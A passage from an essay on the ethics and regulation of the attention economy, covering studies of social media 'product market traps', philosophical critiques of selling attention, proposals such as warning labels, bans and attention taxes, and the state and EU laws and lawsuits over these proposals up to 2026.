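which compares using it with being the only one to leave. The benefit of the platform's existence is

u(1, X) − u(0, 0),

which compares using it with a world where nobody does. Suppose that a student's well-being would be 100 without Instagram, 70 as the only person not on it, and 80 as a user. She gains 10 by joining, but Instagram has cost her 20. The researchers call this a product market trap. It does not require weak self-control or any mistake on her part.

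They tested the idea with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked about a deactivation by all participating students at the same university, which would go ahead if two thirds of the university's students signed up. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could affect what they were paid and whether they had to deactivate.

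| Average value to current users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If only this student leaves | $55 | $47 |
| If the others have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| If everyone taking part leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay for everybody to leave. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would do so. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) add in *Product market traps in social media* that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would also pay to have it gone. When the researchers asked people why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. To check that the method did not make every product look bad, they gave other students the same choices about map apps. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

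These results seriously weaken the argument from popularity. A service's billions of users are not proof that it makes them better off, and valuations that assume everybody else will stay can miss the whole problem. The valuations in these results are also much lower than Rinehart's, since at $55 for four weeks, a year of TikTok would be worth about $700.

However, the results don't show that users are vulnerable in Satz's sense. An average student would give up TikTok for about $2 a day, and nobody would go without food or medicine at that price. Four weeks is short enough for friends to wait, and leaving could be a disaster for a few students despite the low average. But for most of these students, the problem seems to be that other people's choices have made their options worse, as in Satz's argument about the kidney trade. That is a real objection to a market, but it differs from the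 objection that people have no choice.

The exact numbers warrant caution. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who declined may like the platforms more. The results also differed when the researchers simply asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, about half the share who would pay for everybody to leave for four weeks. Some may welcome a month without TikTok on campus but not want to lose it for good. Among Instagram users, 57% said yes, more than the share who would pay.

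Newer work suggests why it is hard to leave a platform when others stay. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared one person deactivating TikTok with a proposed American ban that would remove everybody at once. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, probably because their friends would be moving to those apps too. So somebody who leaves alone has worse alternatives than somebody who leaves when everyone else does. Closing one platform could also just move users to another that is hard to leave for the same reason.

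### What do platforms sell?

In *The attention market* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Browne and Watzl criticise the market without relying on addiction or exclusion. They argue that platforms sell attentional landscaping potential, the ability to influence what people attend to by changing what they see and hear. A shoe company that buys a place in a feed gets a chance to shape what the user notices, but it doesn't get the user's attention itself, because the user may scroll past. In *The Commodification of Attention* (2025), by contrast, Campbell objects to treating attention itself as a commodity.

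This affects whether users can consent. Somebody who sells a bicycle knows what they are giving up and can set a price, but somebody who lets a company influence what they notice is giving it access to a capacity that shapes their experiences, beliefs and actions. They cannot foresee how this will change them, so they cannot price it. They may also later judge the deal by standards that it has altered. Browne and Watzl conclude that the classical liberal defence of free markets, which relies on people's ability to decide for themselves what to trade, does not cover this market. Autonomy is under threat even if every company means well and nobody can prove any harm.

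The political shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X illustrates Browne and Watzl's argument well, because users could hardly have taken the shift into account when they opened the app. The argument also fits Satz's theory better than the argument from addiction does, because the users it describes, like the woman in Satz's surrogacy example, agree to something they cannot know in advance.

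People often agree to changes in themselves that they cannot predict, which is a difficulty for Browne and Watzl's argument. A student cannot foresee how university will change their beliefs, and a good novel can change what a reader notices for years. Browne and Watzl can answer that a novelist does not auction access to the reader's mind. That is a convincing objection to selling access to advertisers, but it also applies to billboards and commercial television. How much worse the online market is depends on how strongly it influences people, and establishing that requires the kind of evidence the argument was supposed to do without. I think Browne and Watzl give a good reason to be suspicious of the market from the start, but they don't show how bad it is.

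A Buddhist-inspired objection to critics of persuasive technology holds that attending is a practice, which people can do well or badly and which is closely connected to how they live with others. The critics usually assume, as the industry does, that attention is a resource belonging to an individual, and they want individuals to have more control over it. On the Buddhist view, somebody who freely spends an hour envying strangers' holidays is attending badly, even if no notification prompted it.

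Castro and Pham fit this description only in part. They write of users giving companies their "literal attention", and their agency criterion is about individuals, but they also worry about what citizens share and want users to become more mindful. The Buddhist view gives them a reason to care about what people attend to as well as who controls their attention. Control still matters, because people will find it hard to practise attending well if their phones interrupt them every few minutes.

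## What should be done about the attention economy?

Castro and Pham want users to understand what attention-economy services do to them, rather than have governments simply ration screen time. They take American tobacco regulation as a rough model.

Castro and Pham's boldest suggestion is a warning that users cannot skip. Apps and websites would tell visitors that the Department of Health and Human Services has found excessive screen time dangerous to mental health. Castro and Pham point out that arcade games in the 1990s showed slogans like "Winners Don't Use Drugs" when nobody was playing. A gentler version would instead have an industry board rate the risks of each app. The video game industry's trade association set up a similar board in 1994 to assign age and content warnings, and the Federal Trade Commission has praised it.

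A publicity campaign would accompany the labels. Drawing on research on anti-smoking advertisements for young people, Castro and Pham propose that the campaign show the benefits of abstaining, demonstrate how to refuse, and explain how companies market the product. They would be satisfied if users became mindful enough to use tools such as Apple's Screen Time. They would also restrict children's access, but do not suggest an age limit or a way to enforce one.

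The industry board looks like the weakest part. A games publisher can put an age rating on the box and still sell the game to adults, but a company that makes its money by selling people's attention to advertisers would have to give its own app a bad rating for holding that attention.

### How Americans came to smoke less

In 1964, the Surgeon General reported on the harms of smoking, and a year later Congress required warnings on cigarette packets. Castro and Pham stress that this law gave smokers information without banning or taxing cigarettes. Public opinion shifted, with 41% of Americans recognising smoking as a cause of heart disease in 1954 and 91% in 2013. Castro and Pham argue that politicians could not have taken on the tobacco industry without this shift. Tougher laws followed, up to the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which let the Food and Drug Administration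 regulate the industry. Castro and Pham date that act to 2010, but President Obama signed it in June 2009.

The opinion figures cannot show how much the labels contributed, because they start eleven years before the first label and end almost half a century after it. Castro and Pham also cite a passage from Cummings and Proctor (2014), which lists higher taxes, comprehensive advertising bans, graphic warnings on packets, mass media campaigns and smoke-free rules as the measures that have reduced smoking most. Castro and Pham take this to favour changing the social setting over "heavy-handed, paternalistic measures". But only the packet warnings and media campaigns work mainly by informing or persuading people. A tax makes cigarettes more expensive even for people who know the risks, and a smoke-free rule stops people smoking in a bar whatever they believe.

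*Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy*, a later book by Aylsworth and Castro (2024), gives a fuller history. In their account, the tobacco companies were not much troubled when President Nixon signed a ban on television advertisements for cigarettes in 1970. The fairness doctrine had obliged stations to give equal time to announcements about the dangers of smoking, and those announcements were working. The companies moved their marketing elsewhere. In the 1990s, more than 40 states sued them, partly for marketing cigarettes to children. The companies settled, agreeing to stop targeting children and to pay the states billions of dollars.

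The announcements are good evidence for Castro and Pham's campaign, but there is less support for their labels. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, cite studies of smoking to show that information alone can have a limited effect on behaviour, though graphic warnings may make other measures work better.

Labels also fit badly with Castro and Pham's claim that informed users often have too much to lose by leaving. A teenager who quits Snapchat alone may lose touch with her friends, whereas a smoker's lungs get healthier even if nobody else quits. Most of the TikTok users whom Bursztyn and colleagues studied would already have paid for everybody to leave for a month, so they would learn little from a warning.

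The best reply is that a public warning reaches everyone at once. A student who sees it knows that her friends see it too, which may make it easier to suggest that they plan their evenings some other way. Castro and Pham hint at this when they say that tobacco control worked by targeting "network effects". The idea is plausible, but a rule that takes a whole class off a platform at once would solve the problem more directly.

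### What should a label measure?

The proposed warning is about screen time, which is different from the attention economy. Someone reading a novel on a tablet they have paid for is using a screen, but nobody is auctioning their attention. Commercial radio auctions attention without a screen. Belgroun and colleagues add that an hour of a good course on YouTube may be worth more than an hour of short entertaining videos, although both count as the same screen time.

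They suggest a label that grades design instead. Their "AI-Score" would give each app a letter from A to E, like the Nutri-Score on food packaging. An app would gain marks for session limits and a do-not-disturb mode, and lose them for autoplay, endless scrolling, unsolicited notifications and hidden tracking. This is a better version of Castro and Pham's ratings board because it gives users specific information and a company can raise its grade by changing the product. Someone would still have to decide how many marks to deduct for features such as autoplay.

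The evidence is stronger for tools that let users limit their own use than for warnings. In a 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, optional daily limits reduced phone use. This supports Castro and Pham's modest hope that people will use Screen Time. It also suggests that governments could require platforms to offer such limits prominently, which would help users who already know they have a problem.

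### Should attention be for sale at all?

Campbell agrees that the attention economy is noxious but thinks Castro and Pham's approach is too narrow, because it leaves open whether attention should be a commodity at all. Campbell adopts the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account, on which something is properly a commodity only if market norms are appropriate for governing its production, exchange and enjoyment.

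Competition is one of those norms. It serves people well when restaurants try to outdo one another. But when companies compete for attention, each has to match the others' emails, notifications and podcast advertisements, so people get more of all of them. These methods also become less effective over time, so companies need new places to put advertisements. YouTube once showed them only before videos, and now shows them during and after as well.

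In Campbell's most striking example, the Twin Rivers school district in California needed money and sold companies such as McDonald's and Coca-Cola the chance to advertise to its pupils. Other districts issued report cards with the McDonald's logo and gave coupons for good grades. Campbell objects to a market in which every moment at school, in church or in bed becomes a chance to capture someone's attention and sell it, but has no objection in principle to an advertisement in a shopping mall.

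Campbell also argues that people have a right to control their attention. Other philosophers have based this right on mental integrity, autonomy or self-ownership, but Campbell bases it on consent. People have to attend to a proposal, and to their own plans, before they can consent to it. A company that keeps distracting them therefore weakens their ability to consent to anything.

Campbell condemns "supernormal stimuli" rather than every distraction. These stimuli exaggerate things that humans evolved to respond to, which makes them unusually hard to ignore. Examples include very fatty, sugary food and apps that offer something new at every refresh.

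Labels would change none of this. Campbell argues that if selling organs is wrong, gently steering people away from it is not enough. Campbell also does not trust society to develop "social antibodies", informal customs like the taboo on drinking in the morning. Eyal, who wrote the manual on habit-forming apps, is the best-known champion of this idea. Parents might, for instance, agree to delay buying smartphones. But platforms change much faster than alcohol does, and their owners have a strong incentive to get around any custom that works.

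Campbell therefore recommends coercive paternalism. The law would end the sale of attention and make companies adopt another business model. Facebook and TikTok could carry on by charging a monthly fee, or by using a paid version to subsidise a more basic free one. Campbell points out that governments already ban markets in organs and votes.

This probably would not end the competition Campbell describes. Campbell gives the example of Reed Hastings of Netflix, who said the company was competing with sleep. When Hastings said this in 2017, Netflix relied on subscriptions and had no advertisements. A subscription company earns nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing, so it has less reason to keep people up at night. But it still wants them to renew, and autoplay helps with that.

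The argument about invaded spaces also seems to support a narrower measure than a ban. If advertisements are acceptable in malls but not in classrooms, the law can keep them out of classrooms. Campbell would reply that competition pushes companies to exploit any gap in the law. The tobacco companies' move from television to other media lends that reply some support.

A bigger difficulty is the effect on poorer users. Campbell writes that at best "some users will have fun" in the attention economy, but this overlooks people who find customers or keep up with distant relatives on a free service. A fee of $200 a year, which Rinehart estimates is the most a large platform earns from each user, would be trivial for some people and would drive others away. Those who left would be shut out of a network that everybody else still used, which is what makes leaving so hard now. A subsidised free version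 would protect them, but only if enough other people paid.

The current system is also unfair to poorer people. Belgroun and colleagues note that people increasingly need money to get their attention back, so those who cannot pay put up with the advertisements. Satz's concern with equality makes the choice harder, because she would worry both about a public debate that some citizens could not afford to join and about one in which only the rich can think without interruption.

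Castro and Pham can also answer that a legislature would have to pass Campbell's ban over the opposition of companies whose products billions of people use. If they are right about tobacco, a campaign has to change public opinion first. Labels and a ban would then be successive stages of one policy. Satz's theory supports the same order, since she would ban only markets that milder changes cannot fix.

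### Collective bargaining and an attention tax

Browne and Watzl would keep the market but introduce greater transparency and collective bargaining for users. Transparency alone would not meet their own objection, because people who know exactly how a platform sells influence over what they notice still cannot foresee how that influence will change them. Collective bargaining is more promising, because a million users who leave TikTok together can cost it money and stay in touch elsewhere, while a single user who threatens to leave has no power over the company and mostly hurts herself. But somebody would have to organise these users, and a strike would be hard to sustain among people who have never met and can rejoin with one tap.

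Belgroun and colleagues propose a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, on capturing attention. Such a tax makes a producer pay for harm that its prices leave out, as a carbon tax does. A platform has a private marginal cost (PMC), the cost of capturing one more unit of attention. Society bears a social marginal cost (SMC), which includes the harm to others. If Q* is the amount of attention that would be best for society, the tax on each unit should be

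T = SMC(Q*) − PMC(Q*).

Suppose that, at that amount, capturing another hour of attention costs a platform 10 cents and costs society 14 cents in all. The tax would be 4 cents an hour. Platforms would charge advertisers more and sell less attention.

Nobody knows the true social cost, so Belgroun and colleagues turn to a simpler formula by Carnovale and Ramirez (2022). Let xᵢ be the time that user i spends on a platform, and x̄ a threshold that regulators choose. The platform pays

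T = Σ t(xᵢ), where t(xᵢ) = 0 if xᵢ < x̄, and f(xᵢ − x̄) otherwise.

The function f sets the charge for time over the threshold. With a threshold of one hour a day and a charge of one cent a minute, the platform would owe nothing for somebody who watched for 50 minutes and $1.20 for somebody who watched for three hours. It might then stop sending notifications to people close to the threshold. Belgroun and colleagues would add a similar charge for sending too many notifications.

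The threshold fits the evidence on self-control well, because the 2020 experiment found that overuse was heavily concentrated in a minority of people. A tax also leaves adults free to watch as much as they like and doesn't require platforms to display the government's opinions. But no platform would owe tax on someone who spent 50 minutes on each of four platforms. Platforms would also have to identify users reliably enough to add up their time, which is a problem for anyone who already worries about tracking.

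The theory also needs correcting, because an externality in economics is a cost to somebody outside the transaction. A user who becomes miserable from watching too many videos is a party to the transaction, so her misery is not an ordinary externality. The stronger case for the tax comes from Bursztyn and colleagues' finding that each person who joins a platform can make life worse for those who stay off it. Those people are outside the transaction, and nobody compensates them.

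### Duties to protect attention

Castro's work with the philosopher Timothy Aylsworth starts from Kant's ethics instead of Satz's theory of markets. They argue that people must respect humanity, meaning the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends, in themselves as well as in others. Someone who opens a book and ends up on Instagram without deciding to is failing to govern herself. She therefore has a duty to be a "digital minimalist", someone who uses technology intentionally and in ways that do not conflict with her ends. Aylsworth and Castro argue that she also has a duty to be an "attention ecologist" who promotes digital minimalism in others. This second duty applies especially to parents, teachers, employers and software developers.

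The state cannot enforce all of this. Kant distinguishes duties of virtue, which nobody may force people to perform, from duties of right, which the state may enforce to protect freedom. For Kant, coercion is legitimate when it stops someone from interfering with another person's freedom, as when the police stop a thief from taking a car. Aylsworth and Castro apply this to employers who expect staff to answer messages at night, and approve of the French law that makes companies with 50 or more employees negotiate rules on after-hours email.

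They also support restricting children's use of social media, since children's self-control is still developing. They favour Utah's 2023 law, which required parental permission for an account, barred children from social media between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m., and prohibited features known to promote addiction in children. But they think the state should generally leave autonomous adults to make their own choices. They admit some doubt about teaching pupils the dangers of social media, because the American anti-drug programme D.A.R.E. did not noticeably reduce drug use.

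This position seems too cautious by its own standards. Aylsworth and Castro say that developers, as well as employers, hinder people's freedom in using technology. If an app's design weakens an adult's ability to pursue her own ends, a law against that design restrains the developer without restricting the user's choices. It would be no more paternalistic than the law against stealing her car. Campbell could say the same of a ban on violating people's right to attention, so "coercive paternalism" is an unhelpful name for the proposal.

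### Laws and lawsuits by December 2026

Several American states now require warnings much like the one Castro and Pham described, and the companies are fighting them in court. Minnesota's law requires a mental health warning on the login page, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. NetChoice, a trade group for companies such as Meta and TikTok, argues that the law violates the First Amendment's free speech protections. MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) quotes its complaint that websites would have to "speak the state's message" on a disputed subject. Hoggard (2026) reported in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked* that the law was on hold on 1 July. The state was still defending it in August.

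The dispute over Colorado's law, which covers young users, is about whether its warning is true. American courts generally let governments make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts, but are much stricter about other compelled statements. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups told a federal appeals court that the warning is "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). The state replied that it only requires "factual, research-based information", as quoted in MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). California's warning law also faced a First Amendment challenge in October, according to Bilyk's *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (2026).

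Tobacco is a poor guide here, because a cigarette is not a means of speech. Castro and Pham's wording is also hard to defend as uncontroversial, since the average harms in the large experiments were small and the effects on teenagers are uncertain. A label telling users that many people spend longer on these apps than they intend would be easier to defend and more relevant to the agency criterion.

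American courts have disagreed about restrictions on minors. In June 2026, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent requirements but kept a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Ohio's law restricting minors. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis criticise that court for relying on frightening stories and ignoring evidence that complicates them. They had warned that the Supreme Court's 2025 approval of age checks for pornography sites would extend to other websites.

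Australia has gone further and, since 10 December 2025, has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A national limit has an advantage over any warning, because a 14-year-old who loses her account knows that her classmates are losing theirs. But the limit works only if most of them leave. If half the class gets round the age check, the children who obey are worse off than before. The whole class may also move to an app that the law does not cover. The number of accounts that companies close will therefore be a poor measure of whether the policy has helped.

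The European Union has focused on design. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, for instance by changing their recommender systems. In 2023, the European Parliament complained that EU law did not adequately address addictive design. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The EU's approach comes closer to addressing Castro and Pham's objections than a warning about screen time does, because it concerns the features that keep people watching and applies to adults too.

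Lawsuits in the United States also target design. Seattle's public schools sued the owners of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat in January 2023, and more than 40 other school districts had followed by the time Aylsworth and Castro wrote their book. The $6 million that the Los Angeles jury awarded against Meta and Google is too little to matter to either company. Thousands of similar verdicts would work like a tax on harmful design, and the threat of them could push the companies to settle, as it did with tobacco companies.
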